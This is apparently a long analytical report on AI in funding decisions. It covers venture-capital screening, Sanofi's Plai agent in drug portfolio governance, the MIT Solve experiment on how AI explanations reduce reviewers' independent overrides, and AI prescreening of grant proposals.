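Past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A fund knows how its own investments did and can follow companies that other investors financed, but it can't know how companies that nobody financed would have done with its money. This is why DealsFlow excludes rejected deals when it adjusts forecasts using similar past deals.

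Lyonnet and Stern partly solved the problem because French tax records show revenue for companies with and without venture backing. A company that grew well without a fund's money was probably a good prospect. The records don't show which companies closed for lack of money but would have become very large with it, and those may be the most costly to miss.

A fund could test the software's rejections by investing in some of the rejected companies at random. Suppose 1% of them would return fifty times the money and the rest would return nothing. If the fund put $100,000 into each of 100 such companies, it would spend $10 million, get back $5 million on average, and wait perhaps eight years for the result. There is also a 37% chance that it would pick no successes at all and learn very little. Partners could instead read a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the scores, which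 would be much cheaper. This would show what kinds of company the software removes, though it would not prove whether the partners or the software were right.

Selective labels also distort the record of human overrides. If a partner backs a company that the software rejected, the fund invests and eventually learns whether the partner was right. If a partner vetoes a company that the software recommended, the fund may never learn, because a company that later closes may have been weak or may just have failed to raise the money. A fund that reviews its overrides will therefore see every mistaken investment but few of the mistaken vetoes, and may wrongly conclude that partners should override the software only to reject companies.

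Unaided human judgment is not a safe alternative. Partners also never see most of the opportunities they miss, which may be one reason their biases last. Lyonnet and Stern estimate that graduates of elite schools were three times as likely to receive venture funding as their effect on predicted exits justified. Founders in Paris were twice as likely, and men 1.4 times as likely. Davenport likewise found signs that investors rely too much on founders' backgrounds. In Chicago Booth's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners*, he says many investors insist on seeing the passion in a founder's eyes, which he considers overconfidence. Partners can also become attached to failing companies they have backed.

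Software can inherit these biases if it learns from investors' past choices. Lyonnet and Stern avoided using exits as their main target because venture funds help their own companies exit. Bae and colleagues count a start-up as successful if it raises a later round, which partly measures whether other investors liked it. Some of the firms that Hellmann and colleagues interviewed give less weight to elite education or hide founders' gender from their models. A fund can correct a bias more easily in software than in a partner's intuition, provided that someone there notices the bias.

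Fewer people may be able to notice changes in the portfolio. Hellmann and colleagues found that many firms are cutting or not replacing junior analysts, whose first-pass screening AI can now do. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that firms will lose skill this way. The effect on future partners may be limited, though, because Jackson and Strebulaev found that people who join at the most junior level were already much less likely to become partners than those who join midcareer.

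### When many funds use similar models

A founder wrongly rejected by one fund can normally try another. Suppose each of ten funds has a 70% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular founder. The chance that all ten reject her is about 3% if their errors are independent, but 70% if they all rely on the same score. Real funds fall somewhere in between. This was true before AI too, because human investors also share preferences for certain schools and cities.

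Hellmann and colleagues' interviews suggest that venture capital funds increasingly rely on the same information. Many firms buy data from the same few suppliers, such as PitchBook and Crunchbase, so they receive the same alerts and find the same companies. Founders of the highest-ranked companies may get several offers in quick succession and can bargain for better terms. The interviews contain less information about founders of the lowest-ranked companies, and nobody appears to have measured how often different funds' systems reject the same companies.

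Similar models could also make their own predictions come true. If many funds use a score that predicts whether a start-up will raise another round, a high score attracts investors and the start-up raises the round. The next version of the model then learns from this apparent success. The fund that judges founders by their earlier investors adds to the effect, since its money follows firms that already have a good record. Some founders now also add keywords to their websites that they think the software looks for.

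Funds that use the same data may still build different portfolios. Hellmann and colleagues expect large firms to build their own systems and smaller ones to specialize. Some funds set their filters loosely to avoid screening out unusual companies. Others let a single partner champion an early investment without majority support on the committee. A fund could extend that right to companies its software has rejected, but this would only help companies that a partner has heard of.

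## Sanofi's AI agent in drug portfolio decisions

Drug companies, like venture funds, pay for many projects that fail and wait years to learn which were worth the money. The French drugmaker Sanofi uses an AI agent called Plai in deciding which projects to fund. Paul Hudson, Sanofi's chief executive until February 2026, said that drug development committee meetings begin with the agent's assessment of whether a drug should go on to the next phase of trials. Nearly everything known about Plai comes from Sanofi and its executives.

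A drug usually goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests it on many patients before the company applies for approval. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Don’t delegate the AI revolution*, Hudson said that a drug in phase 1 is eight to ten years from launch and has a 90% chance of failing. A phase 3 trial might cost $500 million and still has a 30–35% chance of failing, so starting one is among the largest funding decisions a drug company makes.

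### What Plai does

Sanofi (2023) announced that it was rolling out Plai, an app developed with the AI company Aily Labs, to support thousands of its decision makers. The app combined data from across the company and let users try "what if" scenarios. A Sanofi manager told Drug Discovery & Development that the app starts with dashboards, to which the company adds AI predictions and simulations. According to Petrosyan's *Smarter R&D Decisions with AI*, Helen Merianos, Sanofi's head of R&D strategy and portfolio management, said at an MIT event in April 2025 that this kind of platform had replaced more than 100 Excel files.

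Sanofi's *AI Across the R&D Value Chain*, published in February 2026, gives the fullest account of Plai. According to Sanofi, Plai uses more than a billion data points to predict a program's costs, how long its trials will take to enroll patients, and its probability of success. Sanofi uses it in every governance meeting that decides whether a drug advances. Plai recommends speeding up the strongest programs, taking into account how badly patients need a new treatment, and halting those less likely to succeed or facing heavy competition. Merianos compares it to a colleague who fills an empty chair at the table and whom the others can debate.

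Hudson's descriptions of the agent's advice are not quite consistent. He told McKinsey Quarterly that it gives "a pure yes or no" on whether to go ahead with a phase 3 trial. In *Sanofi CEO*, an article for Fortune, Hudson (2026) wrote that it does not simply answer yes or no but compares the drug with others in development and with other uses of Sanofi's capital. The system may have changed, or he may have been speaking loosely the first time. The difference matters because a committee that receives only a verdict can accept or reject it but has no comparison to examine.

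### An adviser with no career at stake

Hudson's main argument for the agent is that it gives its assessment whether executives like it or not, "because the agent doesn't have a career at stake," as he said in an interview for *How Paul Hudson runs Sanofi's AI 'Fight Club'* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2025). The people in the meeting may have worked on a drug for 11 years, and stopping it could mean admitting that those years came to nothing.

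Research on drug companies supports his view of human managers. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) studied 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. It compared established drugmakers with younger firms that had not yet developed a drug. The younger firms were more likely to move a drug from phase 1 to phase 2, but their phase 2 results were much less promising, and their drugs were less likely to reach phase 3 or win US approval. This pattern was stronger among young firms with large cash reserves, which could presumably continue without persuading new investors. Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers with only one viable drug were reluctant to abandon it, even when abandoning it would have been better for shareholders.

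The same study suggests that Sanofi has less to gain from such an agent than a small company. Managers of established firms with several drugs in development were more willing to drop unpromising ones, and Sanofi is that kind of firm. A project team at Sanofi may still behave like a small company with one drug, since its members' jobs can depend on the project. But the study compared whole companies, so it can't show how common this is.

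Although an AI agent has no career at stake, it can still pass on the optimism of people who do. If a project team gives an optimistic estimate of how many patients will want the drug, the agent's forecast will also be optimistic unless the model corrects for it. The committee may then trust the forecast more than it would have trusted the team.

### How two percentage points can reverse a ranking

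A simple formula shows how much can depend on the predicted probability of success:

expected value = probability of success × value if successful − remaining cost.

The formula excludes money already spent, so the 11 years people have worked on a drug don't count in its favor. Suppose a company can afford only one of two drugs, A and B.

| | Drug A | Drug A, less optimistic | Drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
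| Probability of success | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Value if successful | $2,000 million | $2,000 million | $2,600 million |
| Remaining cost | $400 million | $400 million | $480 million |
| Expected value | $200 million | $160 million | $170 million |

Drug A is the better investment if its chance of success is 30%, but drug B is better if A's chance is 28%. The two tie when A's chance is 28.5%, and companies usually can't estimate a drug's chances that precisely. Even if a company had records of 100 comparable drugs with a true success rate of 30%, the rate it observed would typically be off by four or five percentage points through chance alone. Reducing the typical error to 1.5 points would take more than 900 comparable drugs.

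A committee could therefore spend an hour on strategy and vote unanimously for drug A without discussing the probability estimate that put A first. The committee has formal authority, but whoever supplies that estimate may have real authority over the choice, even without being dishonest. An analyst has to decide which past drugs are comparable, and a reasonable change to the list could easily move the estimate by two points. Cutting drug A's estimated value by 5%, or adding $30 million to its costs, would also bring it level with B.

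The formula includes all the remaining spending, even though a company can often stop early if a drug is failing. In 2026, Sanofi stopped one phase 3 trial of riliprubart, a drug for a nerve disease, on the advice of an independent monitoring committee, according to the transcript of LSEG's *Q2 2026 Sanofi SA Earnings Call* (2026). If half of drug B's possible failures became apparent after half the money was spent, the option to stop would save $90 million on average and raise B's expected value to $260 million. Sanofi does not appear to have published whether Plai accounts for this option, or how it combines its predictions into a recommendation.

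Sanofi's stated reasons for halting a drug include a lower probability of success. This criterion alone would always favor drug A over drug B, even if A's chance of success were 28%, which would make B the better investment. Venture funds that rank start-ups by their chance of survival also risk passing over better investments. Hudson said he wanted to raise the success rate of phase 3 trials from 70% to 80%. A company can achieve this by choosing better drugs or by avoiding risky ones, and the success rate alone would not show which it had done. Hudson seems to have meant choosing better drugs, since he also said that capital freed by better predictions should go to "programs that reach for the miracles."

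### Who checks the inputs

When Merianos joined Sanofi about four years ago, R&D discussions focused on validating data inputs. Now, she says, automation handles the inputs and the committees can talk more about strategy. This is an improvement if senior scientists used to spend meetings reconciling spreadsheets. But the inputs can determine which of two drugs is chosen, so somebody has to check them, and Sanofi does not say in its account who does. It could be the project teams, Merianos's department, the company's data scientists or Aily Labs. The project teams have an interest in seeing their drugs continue, and Aily Labs benefits if its product looks accurate.

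Moving from 100 spreadsheets to one platform also means that a single mistake can affect more drugs. An error in one spreadsheet might distort the case for one drug, while an error in the success rate that a shared model uses for skin diseases would distort the case for every skin drug. But an auditor can examine one platform much more easily than 100 files. Merianos told her MIT audience that leaders can't engage with an analysis they don't understand, and that Sanofi built its system to involve them.

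Hudson's story about early resistance shows that people at Sanofi understood the power of controlling data. In 2021 he walked into a meeting of 32 people and asked what they were doing. "We’re deciding how not to give you the data," the leader replied, explaining that it would be unwise to hand it over without telling Hudson what to think about it. A platform that gives the chief executive direct access to the data shifts some authority from his staff back to him.

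Plai may therefore have strengthened human control at the top of the company, at the expense of people lower down. How much depends on whether the executives could judge what the platform showed them. Hudson told Edgecliffe-Johnson that he had no interest in AI and did not understand it, but had found it better than his own people at predicting what would happen next. An executive in that position no longer depends on his department heads to interpret the data, but he depends on whoever builds and maintains the model. The staff's interpretation may also have been useful, since someone who runs a trial may know, for instance, that enrollment looks slow only because two hospitals reported late.

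Sanofi's safeguard is a policy on responsible AI use "with humans always in the loop." Merianos says that AI is imperfect and only as good as its data, and that governance committees may lose trust without human perspectives. She adds that people remain essential to interpret nuance, recognize blind spots and ensure confidence. Ensuring confidence, unlike recognizing blind spots, is not a check on the system, because a committee can be confident in a wrong number.

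The committee's veto appears meaningful in some respects. The committee can overrule the agent, since Hudson said that following it is optional and compared it to the navigation app Waze, whose route a driver can ignore. The committee should also have enough time to check the agent's advice, because a drug company can spend weeks on this before a phase 3 trial, whereas Amazon's vendor managers had seconds for each product. An independent review costing $500,000 would add 0.1% to the cost of a $500 million trial.

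It is harder to tell whether committee members can disagree with the agent without being penalized. Hudson said that employees who don't want AI agents to judge them harshly are improving their performance. They may be preparing better evidence or learning which proposals the model scores highly. Members also risk more blame by backing a drug against the agent's advice than by following its advice to stop a good one.

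### The effect of hearing the agent first

People who hear a number before making their own estimate tend to stay close to it, even when they have reason to doubt it. Psychologists call this anchoring. Opening a committee meeting with an AI system's assessment could anchor everyone present.

Suppose five members would privately put drug A's chance of success at 20%, 22%, 25%, 28% and 30%, for an average of 25%. The agent opens with 35%, and each member moves 40% of the way toward that figure. The average rises to 29%, which increases drug A's expected value from $100 million to $180 million and puts it ahead of drug B. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates also shrinks from ten points to six, so the committee appears to agree more than it does.

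If the agent forecasts better than the members do, moving toward its figure improves the decision. But the company loses a record of what its experts thought independently, which could help show whether they had information the model lacked. Members could keep that record by taking a few minutes to write down their estimates before seeing the agent's. Merianos said at MIT that Sanofi's aim was not to get the "right answer" but to make "the room smarter," and recording the members' estimates first would probably serve that aim better.

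Any speaking order influences the committee, though. When a project's leader speaks first, the committee starts from her hopes for the drug. Hearing a skeptical forecast first may offset that, so Sanofi could have good reason to prefer it. The company has not published a comparison of the two orders.

### What Sanofi has not published

Sanofi does not appear to have disclosed how often its committees depart from Plai's recommendations, which drugs it stopped on the agent's advice, or how the agent's predictions compared with later results. Merianos says that many other drugmakers are not yet using AI in governance at this scale, but the company's account includes no data on its rivals. Hudson gave figures for other uses of AI, such as an 80% reduction in out-of-stock products, but these do not measure whether Plai picks the right drugs.

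Sanofi may not yet know whether its agent's forecasts are accurate. A forecaster's probabilities are accurate if drugs given a 70% chance succeed about 70% of the time. In 20 such phase 3 trials, the expected number of successes is 14, but anything from 10 to 18 would be unsurprising. A company would need roughly 290 trials before adopting an agent and 290 after to reliably detect an improvement in the success rate from 70% to 80%, and it would probably replace the model several times before completing that many.

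Predictions about enrollment are much easier to check, because the company learns within months how many patients have joined a trial. Sanofi says Plai warns when recruitment slows and recently guided phase 3 trials for atopic dermatitis, a form of eczema, by forecasting their progress. Accurate forecasts of trial progress would justify trusting the agent on trial schedules, but they would be weak evidence that it can judge whether a drug works or will sell.

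Eczema also provides the clearest example of what outsiders cannot learn. In early 2026 Sanofi planned to seek approval for amlitelimab, an experimental eczema drug, despite mixed clinical data, according to Pee in *Sanofi gives up on amlitelimab in atopic dermatitis*. In July the company dropped the drug for eczema. Fierce Biotech quoted Sanofi as having first committed to filing on "the totality of data" and later finding that the totality of the evidence did not support further development. Sanofi's account of Plai describes eczema trials but does not name the drug. When Sanofi planned to file, the committee may have followed the agent's advice, overruled it, or never asked for it. The public record fits all three possibilities, which have very different implications for who controlled the decision.

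### Hudson's removal and the new management

Sanofi's board removed Hudson on February 12, 2026, two days after his Fortune article appeared. Reuters' *Sanofi ousts CEO Hudson after stalled turnaround at vaccine giant* (2026) attributed this to a stalled effort to replace drugs that will lose patent protection, and to pressure from US vaccine policy. The company's shares had fallen by about 25% in a year, after a series of disappointing trial results. Reuters does not mention Plai, and there is no evidence that the agent played any part in his removal. The failed trials are not much evidence against Plai, since by Hudson's figures about a third of phase 3 trials fail. Sanofi continued to promote Plai without Hudson, publishing Merianos's account 12 days after the board's decision.

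The board wanted his successor, Belén Garijo, to bring "increased rigor" to the company's strategy, according to its statement in BioPharma Boardroom's *Sanofi Appoints Belén Garijo as CEO, Signaling Bold Leadership Shift*. Fierce Pharma's *Sanofi’s new CEO ‘looking deeply’ at late-stage pipeline as clinical clearout continues* adds that her task includes strengthening R&D governance. By the end of July she had ended development of amlitelimab for eczema and stopped programs for itepekimab and balinatunfib. She was still reviewing the remaining late-stage drugs.

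On her first results call, on July 30, Garijo criticized how Sanofi had been making these decisions, saying that for a time it had not been very clear where critical decisions belonged, according to the LSEG transcript. She now expected scientists to judge whether phase 2 data justified a phase 3 trial. She also warned against "dreaming on a target product profile" without rigorous assumptions. A target product profile describes what a company hopes a drug will do and is used to estimate sales.

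Garijo's criticisms are hard to reconcile with Merianos's account from five months earlier. Merianos said Sanofi had learned from the racing team McLaren to be clear about who makes each decision, but Garijo found that clarity missing. Merianos also welcomed the end of long discussions about inputs, while Garijo thought some phase 3 decisions had rested on poor assumptions, which are a kind of input. The two may have been describing different periods or different kinds of input. Still, Garijo's remarks suggest that having an AI agent in governance meetings had not ensured that people examined the assumptions behind a large trial.

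Like Hudson's agent, a new chief executive has not spent years on the projects she reviews, which makes it easier for her to stop them. She may even be too willing to do so, because investors will blame her predecessor for drugs she cancels now but blame her for those that fail later. Her decisions to end three programs therefore do not prove that the earlier committees were wrong to continue them.

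Nobody mentioned Plai or AI during the July call, although it lasted more than an hour and dealt at length with how Sanofi chooses drugs. This is weak evidence of a change, because executives on such calls mostly answer investors' questions and no analyst asked about the agent. On the same day, Sanofi (2026) still described itself as "AI-powered" in a notice about its financial report, and Sanofi's *Mise en ligne du document «Q3 2026 aide-mémoire »* (2026), a notice from October, says that the company uses AI on a large scale. Both phrases come from the company's standard description of itself. According to Everson (2026), in *Sanofi appoints Paulo Fontoura as Global Head of R&D*, the new head of R&D came from Xaira Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to discover drugs, so he seems unlikely to oppose AI on principle.

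Dow Jones' *Sanofi CEO Sets Sights on Deals to Drive Turnaround* (2026) reported in October that Garijo expects to need acquisitions or partnerships to complement the company's turnaround. Plai may be less useful for evaluating drugs that other firms developed, because it draws on data from across Sanofi. Sanofi has not announced whether its committee meetings still begin with the agent's assessment.

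## A field experiment on AI advice in judging innovations

Researchers working with MIT Solve, a program that finds and funds social entrepreneurs, directly measured how AI advice influences people who screen proposals. Sanofi, where much more money is at stake, has not published data on how its AI agent affects the committees that hear its assessments. The researchers asked 228 people to screen 48 proposals, sometimes with advice from an AI system, and collected 3,002 judgments. The advice led reviewers to reject more proposals. When it came with written explanations, they followed it more closely on matters of opinion, but the quality of their decisions did not clearly improve.

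Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) published a short first version of the paper as *The Narrative AI Advantage*. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) expanded it in April 2025 with much more detailed results. The team retitled it *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* later that year and revised it again in 2026. The versions agree on how far people followed the AI but differ on whether following it helped.

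### The screening task

MIT Solve's winners receive $10,000 and access to further funding. Its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge drew 531 submissions, and the researchers picked 48 at random. They studied the first stage of selection, which usually eliminates about half of the submissions before any outside judge reads them.

A proposal has to meet five criteria at this stage. MIT Solve's staff regard three as objective: the product must be at least a prototype, address the challenge, and depend on technology. The other two, which they regard as subjective, are that the application is complete, appropriate and intelligible, and that it is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

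The researchers gave GPT-4 examples of past decisions and had it assess each proposal against one criterion at a time. For each criterion, it produced an explanation of about 200 words and a probability that the proposal qualified. They counted anything below 75% as a failure because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the submissions, but acknowledged that the threshold was somewhat arbitrary. With this threshold, the AI recommended passing 20 of the 48 proposals.

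Each reviewer worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no AI advice, a pass or fail recommendation on each criterion, or the same recommendation with a written explanation. All reviewers could read the full applications, and a timer counted down two and a half minutes for each one. Even in the condition without AI advice, reviewers could open an AI-written summary of the application.

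*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes all 228 reviewers as experienced evaluators, but only 72 were MIT Solve staff, judges or affiliates. The other 156 were undergraduates at the University of Washington and members of a leadership program for low-income students and recent graduates.

### How far reviewers followed the AI

Reviewers without AI advice passed 68% of proposals. Those who saw only the AI's recommendation passed 62%, and those who also saw an explanation passed 57%. Lane and colleagues estimate that AI advice of either kind made a reviewer 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal.

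Reviewers' judgments matched the AI's 54% of the time without advice, 73% with the recommendation alone and 75% with an explanation. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, by the technology firm Okoone, reports almost the same figures from the 2026 revision. Advice therefore reduced disagreement with the AI from nearly half of cases to about a quarter. An organization that looked only at its own records would see people overriding the AI in about a quarter of cases, and could mistake this for vigorous oversight because it wouldn't know how often they would have disagreed without advice.

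The April 2025 results show a difference in influence between the two kinds of advice when split by the AI's recommendation and its reason for rejecting a proposal, though the two look equally influential in these totals.

| AI's recommendation | Agreement with no advice | Agreement with recommendation alone | Agreement with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on objective grounds | 59% | 82% | 79% |
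| Reject on subjective grounds | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Explanations raised agreement with the AI by about 12 points when it recommended rejecting a proposal on subjective grounds. They made no detectable difference when it recommended passing a proposal or rejecting one on objective grounds.

Press accounts emphasize how readily people accepted rejections. This is partly because reviewers and the AI disagreed about rejections so often to begin with, so there was more disagreement to reduce. When the AI recommended passing a proposal, disagreement fell by nearly half, from 22% to 12%. When it recommended rejection on subjective grounds without an explanation, disagreement fell by only about a quarter, from 76% to 56%. Reviewers were fairly resistant to unexplained judgments about quality, and a good deal less so when the AI explained them.

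MIT Solve's own experts responded to the AI's rejections much as the students did. The two groups differed mainly when the AI recommended passing a proposal and explained why, which raised the students' pass rate by about 16 points and the experts' by about three.

Some of the extra rejections reflect what MIT Solve wanted. GPT-4 was prompted to pass only proposals that clearly met the criterion, and the researchers set the threshold to match the organization's target. Reviewers had been more lenient than this target, and the advice moved them closer to it, as a firm instruction from a manager might have done. Whoever writes the prompt and sets the threshold gains influence over the reviewers, much as Amazon's executives did by setting automation targets. But GPT-4's assessments still affect which proposals fail, since the threshold mainly determines how many do. Reviewers working without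 advice agreed with only 24% of GPT-4's subjective rejections.

### Checking or deferring

The researchers call the result an oversight paradox, because explanations intended to help people check an AI's recommendation can also persuade them to accept it. A reviewer can check a claim that a proposal has no prototype by searching the application for one. But no single fact settles whether a proposal is worth a judge's time, so an explanation of that judgment is mostly an argument.

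According to the retitled conference paper, reviewers agreed more when the explanations were persuasive and when the assessments of different criteria were consistent with each other. A single model wrote all five explanations, so a misreading of the proposal could easily affect several of them in the same way. Their consistency is therefore less reassuring than it would be if five people had assessed the criteria separately.

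Reviewers also had little time to check anything. Five explanations of 200 words each would take four minutes to read at 250 words a minute, but the timer allowed two and a half minutes for the explanations and the application together. Yet reviewers who received explanations spent about as long on each decision as the others did. Anyone who read the explanations closely presumably read less of the application.

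The researchers recorded mouse clicks for everyone except MIT Solve's staff, to see how actively people examined each proposal. Lane and colleagues concluded that reviewers who clicked more were more likely to override an explained rejection on objective grounds, and took this as a sign of scrutiny. Their regression supports this conclusion less strongly than they suggest. Among reviewers without advice, those who clicked more rejected far more of these proposals. Explanations weakened that relationship but did not reverse it, so the most active reviewers in the explanation group still passed slightly fewer proposals than less active ones. Reviewers also chose how much to click, so those who clicked a lot may differ from others in ways that affected their decisions.

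The 2026 revision, as quoted by Wright, is more pessimistic. It concludes that explanations suppress "productive overrides," in which a person correctly rejects bad advice, "by substituting persuasive text for independent verification."

Higher agreement with the AI can be harmful even if the AI is usually right. Suppose it recommends rejecting 100 proposals, 30 of which deserve to advance. With the recommendation alone, reviewers reject 70% of the weak proposals (49) and 50% of the good ones (15). With an explanation, they reject 80% of the weak proposals (56) and 70% of the good ones (21). They therefore reject seven more weak proposals but also six more good ones, which is worthwhile only if losing a good proposal does less than about 1.2 times as much harm as passing a weak one. At a first screening, a weak proposal that gets through takes perhaps half an hour of an outside judge's time,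 while a good one that is rejected loses its chance of funding.

### Whether the decisions improved

The April 2025 version used scores from MIT Solve judges, each of whom rated six of the 48 proposals. When reviewers had no AI advice, the proposals they passed scored 0.15 points higher for innovativeness than those they rejected. The gap was 0.37 points when reviewers saw only a recommendation and 0.31 when they also saw an explanation, so both kinds of advice seem to have helped them tell better proposals from worse ones. The conference paper also reports that both kinds beat unaided screening and that explanations added nothing to quality. It warns that explanations may lead reviewers to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential. If so, the effect would resemble what Bonelli found among venture funds that adopted data technology.

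The 2026 revision uses a different measure of decision quality. According to Okoone, the researchers counted how often reviewers departed from four experts' decisions about which proposals should have advanced. By this measure, recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with explanations did not. Explanations reduced the number of weak proposals that reviewers passed but "substantially" increased the number of good ones they rejected. These results don't necessarily conflict with the earlier ones, since stricter reviewers can pass a better group of proposals on average while rejecting more good ones.

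Both benchmarks are expert opinions. Finding out whether the rejected proposals would have improved anyone's health would have required funding some of them and waiting for years. The experiment also covered only one competition, and its reviewers worked under time pressure for course credit or modest pay. An investment committee with a week to study a proposal might check an explanation much more carefully, or might have stronger reasons to want a justification it can cite later.

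The experiment also studied reviewers one at a time. In MIT Solve's usual process, two people screen each proposal separately and meet only if they disagree. That protects applicants when the two make different mistakes, but less so when both read the same AI explanation. If each reviewer has a 24% chance of rejecting a proposal, both will reject it about 6% of the time. At 56% each, both will reject it about 31% of the time, and they will have no disagreement to discuss. (These figures assume that the two decide independently and that all proposals have the same chance of rejection.)

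### Evidence from recruiting and lending

An earlier experiment had a more definite standard of accuracy. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with AI assistance. According to Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, they judged applicants' mathematical ability, and the data came from an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua could compare the recruiters' judgments with real scores.

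He gave some recruiters a better AI than others. According to Big Think's summary, those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and made worse judgments. Recruiters with the weaker AI stayed more alert and improved with practice. Both the title and the recruiters' behavior match the danger that Athey and colleagues described in their model. The result alone doesn't justify buying a weaker AI, because an employer would also want to know how the better one performs when nobody overrides it.

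The obvious remedy, rewarding people for catching errors, becomes expensive, according to research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Modern AI tools fail rarely but unpredictably, so people have to check more cases for each error they find. For the same reason, the firm in the earlier budgeting example stopped its reviews once its AI system improved. Checking may still be worthwhile where a single error could be very costly.

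People sometimes prefer not to know why an AI recommends something. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had participants act as loan officers and decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans from a private US lender, using an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalized women or non-White borrowers, participants became more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations, which Chan calls consistent with willful ignorance. The avoidance faded when the explanations were framed as purely financial or when participants could not see borrowers' demographics.

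Chan's loan officers could see that some financially good advice was unfair, which gave them a reason to reject it. It is less certain whether people can use such information well. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI if its explanation highlighted gender instead of task-relevant facts. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others.

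In a second experiment by Chan, participants had private information about the decision. The AI's explanations complemented this information and made their decisions more accurate, but they undervalued the explanations. For example, a loan officer who knows that an applicant has just signed a large contract needs to know whether the AI has already taken it into account. The officer can learn this from an explanation but not from a risk score alone. The MIT Solve reviewers had no comparable private knowledge, which may partly explain why explanations helped them so little.

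Too little trust in AI is also harmful. *Overcoming Aversion to AI Based Recommendation Systems in Innovation* describes algorithm aversion, in which decision makers prefer their own judgment even when an algorithm performs better. Some MIT Solve reviewers may have acted this way, because they departed from the AI's recommendations 27% of the time even though recommendations alone improved decisions. Indiscriminately encouraging reviewers to override the AI could therefore make decisions worse.

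### What newer models change

The researchers used an April 2024 version of GPT-4, and current models are much better at evaluating written work. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews of academic articles with well-paid experts' reviews that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure King and Worthington could construct. A reviewer who disagrees with a current model is therefore more likely to be mistaken than one who disagreed with GPT-4 in 2024.

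However, reviewing a finished article differs from judging which idea is worth pursuing. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas derived from their own recent papers for qualities such as novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. Automated evaluators, including the best models available, agreed only weakly with the scientists. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better than the leading models and was as consistent as human peer reviewers.

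This favors keeping expert judgment in the process, at least as training data. But the scientists gave higher ratings to ideas that resembled their own, and they valued probability over novelty. A model trained to agree with them will probably learn the same biases, which a funder looking for unusual research may not want.

In October 2026 the research institute Ai2 reported in *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* that small changes in how people set up the task can produce very different verdicts on novelty. A committee that sees one fluent explanation cannot know that a slightly different prompt would have led to the opposite recommendation. Running the assessment several times with different prompts costs little and would at least show which verdicts are unstable.

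More recent experiments on explanations fit the MIT Solve results fairly well. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) covers a study in *Nature Medicine* in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good, for both primary care doctors and people without medical training. Harvard D^3, a research institute at Harvard Business School, describes work on "persuasion bombing," in which an AI tries to persuade professionals who question its output. MIT Solve's reviewers, by contrast, read fixed text and could not ask questions, so the experiment does not show whether a conversation would make people more critical or more compliant.

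### Ways to preserve independent judgment

The simplest design researchers have tested is to show reviewers the AI's recommendation without an explanation. In the MIT Solve experiment, this reduced agreement with the AI's rejections on subjective criteria from 56% to 44% and had no clear effect on objective ones. A funder could therefore show explanations for factual criteria, where reviewers can check them against the application, and show only the recommendation for overall quality. But a rejected applicant may be entitled to a reason, which someone would then have to write.

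Explanations may work better if checking them is easier than doing the original task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* discusses an experiment in which people could verify an AI's summary of a passage either by reading the passage themselves or by examining the summary and its explanation. The two methods took about the same effort, and people accepted the AI's answer. An explanation that points to the sentence describing the prototype in an application would take seconds to check, while a 200-word argument might take a minute.

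The loan officers in Chan's study avoided explanations when their bonuses depended on repayment, so a firm that pays staff only for financial results cannot assume they will read the explanations it provides. Hiding borrowers' demographics made the officers avoid explanations less, but it also removed the information that had led people to object to unfair recommendations.

Researchers have proposed other designs but have not yet shown that they work in this setting. Okoone lists several from the 2026 revision, including reasons for and against each proposal, a warning when the model is uncertain, and an explicit invitation to disagree. The Innovation Growth Lab describes a pilot that compares giving AI advice on novelty and feasibility in stages with giving it all at once.

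Several MIT Solve reviewers suggested in interviews that they should form an opinion before seeing the AI's. Renée Richardson Gosline's group at MIT found related evidence when it asked people to state their own rationale before acting. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *2026 IDE Annual Conference* (2026), this changed their behavior without meaningfully slowing them down.

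For a funder, most of the extra time in judging first would go to settling the disagreements it reveals. Reviewers reached 54% agreement without advice, and at that rate 1,000 proposals would produce 460 disagreements. Settling them would take about 77 hours of staff time if two colleagues spent five minutes on each. A funder that couldn't spare that time could use the method on a random tenth of its proposals, which would take less than eight hours and still show on which kinds of proposal its reviewers' and its AI's ratings differ.

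## Research funders that screen grant proposals with AI

Few organizations publish enough to show how often people overrule the AI systems that help them allocate money. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, is an exception. Its software flags weak applications for biomedical research grants, and two experts check each flag. In the three rounds with full figures, the experts reversed about a third of the flags.

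### How the foundation's software flags a proposal

Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) describe the system in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*. They work for the foundation and its two suppliers, but they are fairly open about errors and the reviewers' complaints.

The program gives researchers in Spain and Portugal up to €500,000 for a single institution or €1 million for a consortium, and funds about one proposal in twenty. At the time of the pilot, about 200 outside experts scored the proposals from 1 to 8, and roughly 80 proposals went on to interviews. The foundation added AI screening before the scoring stage so that the experts would not have to read proposals with almost no chance of being funded.

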